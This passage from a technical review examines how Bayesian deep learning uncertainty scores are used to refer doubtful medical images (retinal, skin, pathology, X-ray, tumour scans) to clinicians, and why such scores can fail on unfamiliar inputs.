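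The last experiment used 49,101 everyday photographs from ImageNet, none of which showed a retina, so a useful uncertainty score would flag nearly all of them. Their average uncertainty was higher than that of the Kaggle images, but the two distributions overlapped heavily because many real retinal images also had high uncertainty. Messidor, which like the ImageNet photographs was not used in training, had the lowest average of the three. Another network, trained to reconstruct the features of familiar images, separated the everyday photographs much better, so a clinic that wants to catch unusable images probably needs a dedicated check.

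### Comparing methods on the same photographs

Filos and colleagues turned this set-up into a benchmark. They trained nine networks per method, each from random starting weights, to detect moderate or worse disease in the Kaggle photographs. Every method ranked images by predictive entropy except the deterministic baseline, which made a single pass and treated outputs near 0 or 1 as certain. They also ran all the networks on APTOS 2019, a collection of photographs from India taken with different equipment.

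The table shows accuracy in percent. The errors column is calculated from the two accuracies before it. Referring half the images at random would catch 50% of errors.

| Method | Kaggle, none referred | Kaggle, 50% referred | Share of errors among referred | APTOS, none referred | APTOS, 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 72% | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3 | 88.1 | 62% | 77.2 | 81.1 |
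| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 67% | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 74% | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| Deterministic network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 56% | 76.5 | 77.5 |

Before referral, all methods score within about a point of each other, so the differences after referral come from how the methods rank images by uncertainty, not from better classification. The ensemble of dropout networks did best on both sets of images. Jaskari and colleagues report that it also came first on familiar data in a larger benchmark, *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2021).

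Mean-field variational inference, the kind Blundell and colleagues use, performed worst of the sampling methods, although it had beaten dropout in earlier tests on small tables of numerical data. Filos and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that researchers had tuned their methods to toy problems. Because the method doubles the number of parameters, they gave it a narrower network to keep the total at 2.5 million, and it is hard to know how much this hurt its performance.

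The half of the images referred by the deterministic method contained 56% of the errors, only slightly more than the 50% expected from random referral. The method used the same trained networks as Monte Carlo dropout and differed only in having dropout turned off and using one pass instead of 100. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of sampling for these networks.

These networks performed poorly, though. Without referral their AUC was 0.820, whereas Leibig and colleagues had reached 0.927 on the same task and test photographs. The deterministic network's accuracy was only 3.4 percentage points above the 80.8% achieved by calling every image healthy. Filos and colleagues had also tuned the weight penalty for dropout and reused that setting for the deterministic baseline.

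### A Finnish hospital and five grades

Jaskari and colleagues tested whether results on competition data would carry over to the images a hospital collects. They obtained 56,419 photographs from routine care in central Finland and held back 11,285 for testing. Of these test images, 10.0% were referable, compared with 19.3% in their Kaggle test set, and only 201 showed severe or proliferative disease. They compared a deterministic network with nine approximate Bayesian methods, including deep ensembles.

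Entropy mostly worked for choosing which images to refer on the yes-or-no task. For dropout networks trained and tested on Finnish images, AUC rose from 0.969 with no referral to 0.981 with 30% of images referred and 0.986 with 50%. Several other methods gained almost nothing, and two had a slightly lower AUC with 30% referred than with none, though the drops were within the margin of error.

When the methods graded the disease in five steps, however, entropy-based referral lowered the weighted kappa for nine of the ten methods on the Finnish test images. For dropout, the kappa fell from 80.3 to 75.3 with 30% of images referred and to 72.1 with 50% referred. Jaskari and colleagues call it "extremely concerning" that methods developed on benchmarks behaved differently on clinical data.

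Their explanation starts from what each measure penalises. To entropy, doubt between "none" and "mild" is as bad as doubt between "none" and "proliferative". Weighted kappa, by contrast, penalises errors by the squared distance between grades, so the second confusion counts 16 times as much as the first. They therefore built a score called QWK-Risk from kappa itself. It starts with $C$, the table of predicted and true grades on validation images, and considers what would happen to kappa if the new image were added with predicted grade $j$ and true grade $i$. The score averages over all the combinations, weighted by the network's own probabilities:

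$$R(x)=-\sum_i p_i\sum_j p_j\,\kappa\big(C+S_{ji}\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to grade $i$ and $S_{ji}$ adds a single image to the table. A high value means that keeping the image would probably hurt kappa. With this score, all ten methods improved on the Finnish images, and dropout went from 80.3 to 87.1 and then 88.6.

The mix of grades may explain part of that improvement. Kappa corrects for chance disagreement, which extreme grades increase. With the mix of grades in the Finnish test set, one more correctly graded severe image raises kappa about 35 times as much as one more correctly graded healthy image. QWK-Risk therefore favours keeping severe cases when the network is confident about them. Entropy may instead refer many of the rare severe cases, leaving a mostly healthy group in which even a few errors depress kappa. A count of the severe cases that the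 network kept and graded wrongly would be easier to interpret than either result.

The new score did not improve referral in every case either. For dropout networks trained on the American photographs and tested on the Indian ones, kappa fell from 83.0 to 51.4 at 50% referral with the new score, whereas it had risen with entropy.

### Bayesian sampling or a weak baseline

The most important feature of the Finnish study is its strong deterministic network. The next table compares that network with Monte Carlo dropout and includes the same comparison from the earlier benchmark. Each entry gives the result without referral and then with 50% referred.

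| Study, training and test images | Measure | Deterministic | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filos and colleagues, American | AUC | 0.820 → 0.849 | 0.821 → 0.878 |
| Jaskari and colleagues, American | AUC | 0.950 → 0.974 | 0.957 → 0.984 |
| Jaskari and colleagues, Finnish | AUC | 0.969 → 0.980 | 0.969 → 0.986 |
| Jaskari and colleagues, trained on Finnish, tested on American | AUC | 0.883 → 0.865 | 0.882 → 0.904 |
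| Jaskari and colleagues, Finnish, five grades, entropy | Kappa | 81.0 → 70.9 | 80.3 → 72.1 |
| Jaskari and colleagues, Finnish, five grades, QWK-Risk | Kappa | 81.0 → 89.4 | 80.3 → 88.6 |

In the benchmark by Filos and colleagues, sampling doubled the gain in AUC from referral. With the better networks, the gain on American images was 0.024 for the deterministic network and 0.027 with dropout. Jaskari and colleagues were surprised by this small difference and attributed it to strong regularisation, meaning the penalties that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. The result fits the exception already seen with JFnet in 2017. Much of the advantage in the two earlier studies probably came from baselines whose confidence was unusually uninformative.

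Dropout still ended ahead on AUC in every row. In the fourth, referral worked with dropout but made the deterministic network worse. That result is the best argument here for sampling, since a hospital may well buy software trained elsewhere. But referral also made a deep ensemble worse in the same test (0.891 → 0.865), so uncertainty over weights is not enough. The Finnish study's error margins come from resampling the test images, so they don't reflect how much results vary between training runs, which matters for differences of 0.01 or less.

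The two kappa rows suggest a different priority for five-grade systems, which is to decide which errors count most before deciding how to sample the weights. Changing the score from entropy to QWK-Risk moved the result at 50% referral by more than 16 points for both networks. Changing from one pass to many raised or lowered it by about one point, depending on the score.

### Smaller and newer studies

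Most other retinal studies cannot settle the question because they lack a comparable baseline or are too small. In *Uncertainty aware and explainable diagnosis of retinal disease*, Singh, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) applied dropout to cross-sectional retinal scans covering four diseases and a healthy class. They used the training scans to set a separate threshold for each class, and report that removing 27 of 113 test scans raised accuracy from 88.5% to 93.7%. However, their table shows 95 scans left, which would mean 18 referrals, and 93.7% matches 89 correct answers out of 95. If 18 is the right number, referral removed 7 of the 13 errors, while random referral would have removed about 2. This is encouraging, but two or three scans either way would change that conclusion.

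*DRetNet* (Okuwobi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses dropout to mark doubtful regions of a photograph for manual review. Five ophthalmologists rated the system highly for trustworthiness. The study gives no accuracy on retained cases, so it does not show whether referral would work. It also removed the uncertainty estimates only together with the two-stage classifier, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, so the contribution of each part is unknown. The ophthalmologists saw the program's predictions and heatmaps when they compared them with their own diagnoses, which may have inflated the reported agreement of 93.4%.

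More recent work tends to estimate uncertainty only in the final part of a large pretrained network. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for retinal screening, trains five classification heads on one frozen feature extractor and calls the result a deep ensemble. This saves much computation, but all five heads receive the same features. If those features don't capture a small haemorrhage, every head will miss it, and their agreement will look like certainty. The benchmark does compare single-pass softmax and entropy scores with 50-pass dropout, which most small studies omit.

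*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) adapts a network pretrained on retinal images. When 73 of 366 APTOS cases were referred, the network missed no disease in the other 293. Only about 129 of those 293 cases were diseased, so a true miss rate of 2% would still be plausible.

### What the simulations leave out

All of these studies measure referral per image, although clinics refer whole patients. Most patients have a photograph of each eye, and an uncertain image of either eye would send the patient to a clinician. If 20% of images are uncertain and the two eyes are independent, 36% of patients would need human review. A patient's eyes tend to resemble each other, so the actual figure would be between 20% and 36%. Savings calculated per image can therefore overstate how much grading time is saved.

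The stored grades are also less reliable than the scores suggest. Leibig and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 10% of the Kaggle images were ungradable by UK standards, yet every image has a grade. It is unclear how many of these ungradable images received high uncertainty from their network. Jaskari and colleagues note that there is no agreed scheme for grading eyes after treatment, so treated severe disease may be given almost any grade. They also suspect that when a photograph is poor, graders sometimes rely on what they expect from the patient's age, type of diabetes and earlier treatment. When a network's output differs from such a label, the simulation counts the difference as the network's error.

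The biggest omission is the clinician's own performance on the referred images. Ayhan, Kühlewein and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-validated estimation of diagnostic uncertainty for deep neural networks*, compared a network's doubts with those of experienced physicians. Their method, test-time augmentation, leaves the weights alone. It makes many slightly altered copies of a photograph, runs each through the same network and measures how much the answers vary. Physicians, too, found the cases with high uncertainty hard to judge. (Other researchers train a network to predict doctors' disagreement directly.)

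This agreement suggests that the score reflects real ambiguity and not just quirks of the network. But it also supports the concern that clinicians will be less accurate on referred images than on those of ordinary patients. A new photograph or an in-person examination might help them, but a stored dataset contains neither.

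## Referral in radiology, pathology and dermatology tested on stored datasets

Networks for retinal and skin images classify one photograph at a time, and each photograph has a label to compare the answer with. Pathology slides are so large that software has to cut them into tiles, and radiotherapy planning needs an outline of the tumour instead of a diagnosis. Before anyone can refer a patient in these two fields, the software has to combine hundreds of tile scores, or millions of scores for the small cubes (voxels) in a scan, into one uncertainty score.

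### Skin lesions

In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2019), Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen used HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 magnified skin photographs in seven categories. About two thirds show ordinary moles, 1,113 show melanoma and only 115 show dermatofibroma, a harmless fibrous lump. They held back 20% of the images for testing, kept all images of the same lesion together in either the training or the test set, and trained each network five times.

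Averaging over dropout passes made all three of their networks more accurate before any referral.

| Network | Passes | Accuracy of the standard network | Accuracy averaged over passes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 27 | 79.63% | 81.02% | 1.39 |
| ResNet-50 | 18 | 80.45% | 82.37% | 1.92 |
| DenseNet-169 | 10 | 81.35% | 83.59% | 2.24 |

Accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points across the five training runs, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. They may be slightly overstated, because the table shows results for the number of passes that gave the lowest test error. But DenseNet-169 already beat its standard version after two passes.

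For referral they ranked the test images by predictive entropy, using DenseNet-169 with 10 passes. Accuracy on the retained images rose from 83.6% to 90% with 25% referred and to 95% with 40% referred. The most uncertain quarter of the images therefore contained about 54% of the errors, and the most uncertain 40% contained about 82%. (The paper's discussion section gives referral rates of 20% and 25% for the same two accuracies. That is hard to square with its other results. At the threshold that gave 95% accuracy, more than 80% of the errors were among the referred images, which is only possible if the network referred at least a third of all images.)

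Unlike most retinal studies, Mobiny and colleagues estimated the combined accuracy of the network and a dermatologist. They took dermatologists' accuracy from earlier work, using values from 60% to 80%. With a dermatologist at 80%, their combined accuracy was almost 90% when the network referred 35% of the images, which is the headline result in the abstract. With a beginner at 60%, the network did better alone, because it was right on about 65% of the images it referred.

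They acknowledge that this assumes the referred images are no harder for dermatologists than other images. If a dermatologist who is normally 80% accurate got only 70% of the referred images right, the dermatologist and network together would reach about 85% accuracy with 40% of images referred, 1.4 points better than the network alone.

The most worrying result is for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common lesions in the collection. Referral improved accuracy for five of the seven lesion types, but not for melanoma or dermatofibroma. For these two, a statistical test found no clear difference in the network's uncertainty between right and wrong answers. The test could easily have missed a real difference for dermatofibroma, with only about 23 cases in the test set, but this is less likely for melanoma, with more than 200 test images.

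The overall accuracy doesn't show this because moles make up most of the collection. Average uncertainty was mostly higher for lesion types with fewer training images, so a referral rule based on entropy tends to refer rare lesions and keep moles, which the network classifies well. Some of the rise to 95% probably comes from the larger share of moles among the images kept. For melanoma, referring any image whose melanoma probability exceeds a low threshold seems better than relying on entropy, as the calculation of harm from missed diseases suggested.

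### From tiles to one score per slide

In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) trained dropout networks to tell follicular lymphoma from follicular hyperplasia. Follicular lymphoma is a cancer of the lymph nodes, and follicular hyperplasia is a benign enlargement that can look very similar. They used a quarter of their 378 slides for testing, and 197 of the 378 had lymphoma. The software cut each slide into 100 to 1,000 tiles of 299 × 299 pixels and gave every tile the label of its slide.

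The network classified about 91% of the test tiles correctly. To diagnose a slide, Syrykh and colleagues averaged the tile predictions:

$$\bar p_{\text{slide}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of tiles and $\bar p_i$ is the probability of lymphoma in tile $i$, averaged over dropout passes. Depending on the magnification, the AUC for whole slides was between 0.92 and 0.99. The best slide diagnoses came from the magnification with the least accurate tile classifier, which they attribute to the larger number of separate tiles it provided.

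Averaging works here because follicular lymphoma usually involves almost the whole specimen. It would work badly for a small metastasis. If 5 tiles out of 500 contained cancer and the network scored every tile perfectly, the slide's average would be only 0.01.

The uncertainty of a slide is harder to define than its diagnosis. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the probability for tile $i$ in pass $t$. Two natural choices are

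$$U_{\text{tiles}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{Var}_t(p_{i,t}),\qquad U_{\text{slide}}=\operatorname{Var}_t\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{i,t}\Big)$$

$U_{\text{tiles}}$ averages the variances of the individual tiles, while $U_{\text{slide}}$ measures how much the diagnosis of the whole slide varies between passes. Suppose the prediction for each of 500 tiles switches between 0.1 and 0.9 from pass to pass, so that $U_{\text{tiles}}$ is 0.16. If the tiles switch independently, their average stays near 0.5 and $U_{\text{slide}}$ is only 0.0003. If they all switch together, the whole slide flips between benign and malignant, and $U_{\text{slide}}$ is also 0.16.

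A clinic would want to know whether the slide's diagnosis changes from one pass to the next. To measure this, the software has to switch off the same units for every tile within a pass, so that one sampled network processes the entire slide. Syrykh and colleagues report neither the number of passes nor the rule they used to combine tile variances, so another laboratory could not reproduce their referral results from the article.

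With every slide included, catching all the lymphomas meant accepting false alarms on 20% of the benign slides. Removing the most uncertain 10% of slides reduced the false alarms to about 2%. On a test set with roughly 45 benign slides, that is a drop from nine false alarms to one. Removing a single atypical lymphoma slide can cause a drop this large, because the cut-off for calling a slide malignant has to be low enough to catch that slide while it is included.

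Accuracy on the remaining slides reached 100% after removing 36% of the slides with a single uncertainty threshold, or 23% with separate thresholds for slides the network classified as lymphoma and as benign. Separate thresholds helped because benign classifications typically had about twice the variance of lymphoma classifications. But removing 23% of the test set, about 22 slides, left only about 73, so a true error rate of 4% would be plausible even with no errors among them. The thresholds were also chosen on the same slides, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones.

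The slide collection is also flawed because the lymphoma cases came from hospitals in Toulouse and Dijon, while all the benign cases came from Toulouse. The network could therefore have learned to associate Dijon's slide preparation with lymphoma. It would then have classified the Dijon slides correctly and with high certainty without detecting the disease itself. This is a serious possibility, since a version trained only on Toulouse slides did very poorly when the test included Dijon slides.

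### Chest X-rays and training for useful uncertainty

Most of these studies train a network in the usual way and rely on its errors having high uncertainty. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, made high uncertainty on errors an explicit goal of training. They used variational networks and ran 80 passes per image. Their largest test had 56,542 chest X-rays in three classes: COVID-19, pneumonia from other causes and no finding.

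Xu and colleagues' method uses the fact that the highest class probability limits the entropy but does not determine it. If the network gives one class a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If it instead splits the remaining 0.4 equally between two classes, the entropy is 1.37 bits. During training, they add a penalty that pushes correct answers towards a confidence above 0.9 and the lowest possible entropy, and wrong answers towards a confidence below 0.9 and the highest possible entropy.

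They report a score called accuracy versus uncertainty (AvU), which Mobiny and colleagues had used under a different name. It is the share of cases that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain:

$$\text{AvU}=\frac{n_{\text{correct, certain}}+n_{\text{wrong, uncertain}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

There is no referral curve, but AvU and accuracy together limit the possible share of images that the chosen threshold would refer. Accuracy minus AvU equals the share of images that are correct but uncertain, minus the share that are wrong and uncertain. For the plain variational network, this difference is 0.52. At most 5% of images can be wrong and uncertain, so the threshold would refer between 52% and 62% of all images. The last column shows the result of the same calculation for each network.

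| Network for chest X-rays | Accuracy | AvU | Implied referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 95% | 0.43 | 52–62% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93% | 0.63 | 30–44% |
| Variational, trained with an older AvU-based penalty | 84% | 0.59 | 25–57% |
| Variational, trained with the new penalty | 97% | 0.90 | 7–13% |

A threshold that refers more than half of all X-rays would be useless in practice, so the new penalty clearly helps at this threshold. It is less clear that the penalty improves the ranking of images. If the best network never referred anyone, its AvU would equal its accuracy of 0.97, which is higher than the reported 0.90. The plain variational network might also have done much better with a higher threshold. A risk-coverage curve would show whether the penalty improves the ranking, because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

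The same doubt applies to their skin images, which also come from HAM10000 but with duplicates of the same lesion removed. The new penalty raised AvU from 0.79 to 0.84, but accuracy also rose, from 81% to 85%, so better classification could explain nearly all of the gain in AvU. The best evidence for the penalty itself is a retinal experiment in which AvU rose from 0.61 to 0.79 while accuracy stayed at 82%. However, average uncertainty fell for both right and wrong answers in that experiment, so some of the gain may also depend on the threshold.

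After training, Xu and colleagues adjusted the probabilities further, with one correction for confident cases and another for doubtful ones. On the X-rays, this nearly halved the distance from their own target curve but increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.56% to 1.00%. On the skin images, the gap shrank from 9.25% to 7.54%. A clinic that wants to use the probabilities in a cost calculation should check that gap as well as the distance from the curve.

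The problem with the lymphoma slides is more extreme in the X-ray data. Each class came from different source collections, so a network could do well by recognising where an image came from. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such effects, and they present the test as evidence about uncertainty rather than diagnosis. But these effects would also make the uncertainty scores less reliable, because a network that recognises the source of an X-ray can assign low uncertainty to an image in which the disease is ambiguous.

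### Tumour outlines

Before radiotherapy, a clinician outlines the tumour on a scan so that the machine can aim the radiation. A network can draw the outline by giving each voxel a probability of being tumour. Its outline is never simply right or wrong. Researchers usually measure its overlap with a clinician's outline using the Dice score,

$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match. For tumours of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth, two experts reach an average of only 0.61 with each other.

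Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2024), in *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*, trained networks on 224 combined PET and CT scans and tested them on 67 patients from another hospital. They compared an ensemble of five networks with an ensemble of five dropout networks that made 60 passes each (300 in total). The dropout ensemble had a mean Dice score of 0.720. Their 2023 preprint of the study, *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification for image segmentation with probabilistic deep learning*, reported a median of 0.776. The mean is lower because some outlines were very poor, and referral should find these.

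Averaging the entropy over all of the roughly three million voxels in each scan, the obvious way to get one score per patient, failed badly. The table shows the correlation between low uncertainty and a high Dice score in the dropout ensemble, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

| Uncertainty score for the patient | Correlation of certainty with Dice |
|---|---|
| Entropy, averaged over the whole scan | −0.26 |
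| Mutual information, averaged over the whole scan | 0.26 |
| Entropy, averaged over voxels predicted as tumour | 0.70 |
| Mutual information, averaged over voxels predicted as tumour | 0.68 |
| Expected Dice score against outlines sampled from the network's probabilities | 0.70 |
| Variation in tumour volume between passes | 0.72 |

When entropy was averaged over the whole scan, patients with the most uncertainty tended to have the better outlines. Sahlsten and colleagues suggest that this is because background voxels make up the vast majority of the scan and dominate the average. Tumour size probably matters too. Uncertain voxels lie mostly along the edge of the outline, so a large tumour has more of them, but it also gets a higher Dice score for the same error at the edge. If a network outlines a spherical tumour with a radius 1 mm too small, the Dice score is 0.84 for a true radius of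 10 mm and 0.92 for 20 mm, although the larger sphere has four times the surface area.

The best measure, also one of the simplest, divides the standard deviation of the tumour's volume across passes by the average volume. Volumes of 9, 10 and 11 millilitres give 0.08, and volumes of 5, 10 and 15 give 0.41. The measure ignores position, so two networks that outlined different places would appear to agree perfectly if the volumes matched. The tests were unlikely to reveal this weakness because Sahlsten and colleagues had cropped every scan around the known tumour.

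Their abstract states that uncertainty correctly predicted the quality of the outline in 86.6% of cases. An outline counted as poor if its Dice score was below 0.61. The percentages in their results imply that 12 of the 67 outlines were poor and that the volume measure flagged five patients, four of them correctly. The measure was therefore right about 58 patients but missed eight of the 12 poor outlines. Calling every outline acceptable would have been right for 55 patients, or 82%.

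A stricter threshold, set on the training data at the uncertainty typical of a Dice score of 0.85, referred 20 patients. The mean Dice score of the other 47 rose to 0.769, still well below 0.85. Small changes to the target greatly changed the number of referrals. The volume measure referred no patients at a target of 0.80 and all but two at 0.90. The 20 referred outlines had a mean Dice score of about 0.60, almost the same as the average agreement between two experts. A clinician who redrew them might therefore come no closer to the stored outlines, even if the new outlines were better for the patients.

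Dropout and an ordinary ensemble performed almost identically. When the volume measure was used to choose whom to refer, the mean Dice score of the retained patients, averaged over referral rates up to 90%, was about 0.78 for both. Sahlsten and colleagues lean towards the ordinary ensemble because running five networks takes much less computation than 300 passes.

### Gains at similar referral rates

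Three of the studies have results for referral rates between 23% and 30%, but each measures something different.

| Study | Share referred | Without referral | Retained cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobiny and colleagues, skin | 25% | 83.6% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
| Syrykh and colleagues, lymph nodes | 23% | AUC up to 0.99 | No errors on about 73 slides |
| Sahlsten and colleagues, throat tumours | 30% | Mean Dice 0.720 | Mean Dice 0.769 |

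These gains can't be compared with one another, because they are measured in accuracy, AUC and Dice, and no conversion between those metrics would make them comparable. The skin and retinal results can be compared by the share of errors found among the most uncertain images. The most uncertain 25% of skin images contained 2.2 times as many errors as a random 25% would, and in the first large retinal test the most uncertain 20% contained about twice as many as a random 20% would. Dropout therefore seems to have ranked errors about equally well on both kinds of photograph.

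None of these studies compared their referral results with referral based on the softmax confidence of a single ordinary network. Mobiny and colleagues had trained such networks and reported their accuracy, but their referral curve has only random referral as a control. This is a large gap because dropout had only a small advantage over a good deterministic network on American retinal photographs. These results show that uncertainty scores can find errors outside the retina, but not that sampling weights is necessary to get such scores. The comparison would be easy even for tumour outlines, since a single network's probabilities are enough to compute the average entropy of the voxels it predicts as tumour.

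### Errors that may be wrong labels

All these results treat the stored label as the truth, which matters most for confident errors. In the skin study, when the network referred 40% of images, about 3% of all images were both retained and misclassified. If 2% of the labels were wrong, regardless of how uncertain the network was, 1.2% of all images would be retained with a wrong label. Even if the network classified those images correctly, they would count as errors and make up 40% of the apparent errors among retained images. This share would grow as referral improved.

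How likely this is depends on where the labels come from. Syrykh and colleagues cite French data in which expert review disagreed with the first pathologist in about 20% of lymphoma cases, with direct consequences for patients. Their own lymphoma labels should be more reliable, because those cases were also stained for marker proteins. The labels on individual tiles are less reliable, because a tile of normal tissue from a lymphoma slide is still labelled "lymphoma". The network may therefore have been right about some of the 9% of tiles counted as errors.

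Wrong labels can also hide real errors. If the people who labelled a dataset repeatedly made the same mistake, a network trained on it may learn to make that mistake confidently, and the test will count its answers as correct. Asking experts to review only the confident answers that differ from the labels would miss these cases. A fairer check would also include a sample of confident answers that match the labels, and hide both the label and the network's answer from the experts.

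## Why unfamiliar inputs can receive low uncertainty

Most of the tests so far used images that resembled the training data. Clinics will also encounter images from new cameras and diseases that were missing from the training set, and uncertainty scores are most needed for these unfamiliar inputs. Simple calculations and toy problems show how a Bayesian network can be more certain about such inputs than about familiar ones.

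### Near the boundary and far from the data

An ordinary softmax network is uncertain mainly along the class boundary, as in the toy problem of Leibig and colleagues. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern. How much averaging over weights helps far from the data depends on how fast the score's spread grows compared with the score.

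Consider an invented example with two classes. The logit is the raw score $z$ that the sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns into a probability. Let $k$ be the distance from the class boundary along one direction, with the training data around $k=1$. Across sampled networks, the logit has mean $m=3k$ and standard deviation $s=k$. The averaged probability is then approximately

$$\bar p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

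| Distance $k$ | Mean logit | Standard deviation of logit | Confidence at the mean logit | Confidence averaged over weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 95.3% | 92.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 99.99% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | almost 100% | 99.1% |

Averaged confidence rises from 93% to 99% as the input becomes less familiar, and it levels off at 99.2%. The spread of the sampled networks' logits is ten times as large at $k=10$ as at $k=1$, but so is the mean logit. Predictive entropy falls from 0.38 to 0.07 bits, so a referral rule based on entropy would refer the familiar input before the unfamiliar one. The standard deviation of the probabilities doesn't solve this, because it also falls, from about 0.07 to 0.03, as nearly all the sampled probabilities approach 1.

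The calculation assumes that the logit follows a normal distribution across sampled weights, and the formula replaces the sigmoid with a similar curve that is easier to average. Exact averaging gives 99.8% at $k=10$, so the approximation doesn't exaggerate the problem. The 3-to-1 ratio of the logit's mean to its standard deviation matters much more. If the mean were only $0.5k$, confidence would level off at 69%.

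The remaining assumption, that mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, comes from how common networks work. A ReLU network consists of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so its logit follows a straight line far enough out in any direction. An earlier proof showed that the confidence of an ordinary ReLU network approaches 100% as the input moves away. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) builds on that result and proves that a normal distribution over the weights, even over those of the last layer alone, keeps a two-class network's confidence below a limit that is less than 100%. This limit can still be close to 100%, as in the example. A broader distribution over the weights lowers the limit but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

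*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same three researchers, adds a random component whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. If the variance in the example were $k^3$ instead of $k^2$, confidence would fall from 93% at $k=1$ to 82% at $k=10$ and 62% at $k=100$.

These results describe what happens when every input value is multiplied by an ever larger factor. Pixel values have a maximum, so a photograph can't be scaled up indefinitely. The theory explains how confidence can rise as inputs become less familiar, but it can't predict the confidence for a particular blurred scan.

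Distance from the training data is also a poor guide to the risk of error. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) compares two classifiers with a single input variable. One is trained only on data near the class boundary and still does well on distant inputs, because it has learned where the boundary lies. The other is trained only on data at the extremes and fails in the middle. A rule that referred every distant input would waste clinicians' time on the first classifier's easy cases.

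Slavutsky and Blei attribute the problem to the standard Bayesian set-up, in which the posterior over weights depends only on the training data, so an unfamiliar input doesn't change it. They also claim that the input therefore doesn't affect predictive uncertainty, which seems too strong, because a fixed set of sampled networks can give similar predictions for one input and different predictions for another. Slavutsky and Blei propose a prior that changes with the new input, so that the range of plausible weights can widen when the input differs from the training data.

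### Spread that need not shrink with more data

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as relevant data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that this can fail to happen when dropout is used with a fixed rate. Copying every training example a thousand times leaves the distribution of dropout predictions unchanged, because training minimises the average loss per example plus a penalty, and copying changes neither. An exact posterior would narrow, because each copy would count as new evidence. For example, if all biases of a coin are assumed equally likely at first, 5 heads in 10 tosses give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, while 500 heads in 1,000 tosses give the same estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.016.

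Osband and colleagues call their own result "somewhat contrived", and real datasets don't grow by copying existing examples. The result also assumes a fixed penalty, whereas the Bayesian derivation of dropout divides the penalty by the number of examples. With that correction, the weights could change as data accumulate, but the dropout rate still would not. In practice, a network trained on 1,000 photographs might have a similar spread to one trained on 100,000, so a clinic could not tell from the score which had too little data.

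Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already described the problem in *Concrete Dropout*. With a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and weights near zero can't fit the data. They therefore learn the rate together with the weights by minimising the variational inference objective. The objective's KL term pushes the rate towards 0.5, but its influence fades as the number of training examples grows, so the rate can fall. Because gradients can't pass through an on-off switch, they replace each switch with a random value between 0 and 1, usually close to 0 or 1.

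They tested this on points scattered around a straight line, with noise of standard deviation 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, epistemic uncertainty fell, the estimated noise approached its true value of 1, and the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. This answers the basic objection, though the final rates are still far from the zero expected with unlimited data. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation but note that nothing guarantees how fast. The test points came from the same distribution as the training points, so the experiment shows that uncertainty can shrink on familiar inputs but doesn't test whether it stays high on unfamiliar ones.

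### New inputs with familiar features

The early layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and the later layers classify the features. Let $h(x)$ be the features of image $x$. If a new image $x^*$ has the same features as a training image $x$, then for every set of weights $\omega$ in the later layers,

$$h(x^*)=h(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p(y\mid h(x^*),\omega)=p(y\mid h(x),\omega)$$

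Sampling the later layers would not reveal any difference between the two images, as with classification heads that share one feature extractor. If $x$ shows a clearly healthy eye, $x^*$ gets the same low uncertainty, even if $x^*$ shows a disease absent from the training data. Researchers call this feature collapse.

Training encourages low uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs because a network only has to keep the information that separates its training classes. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a network can do better on data similar to its training data by relying on misleading correlations and discarding much of the input. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates the problem to neural collapse, the tendency of trained networks to give all images of one class almost identical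 features.

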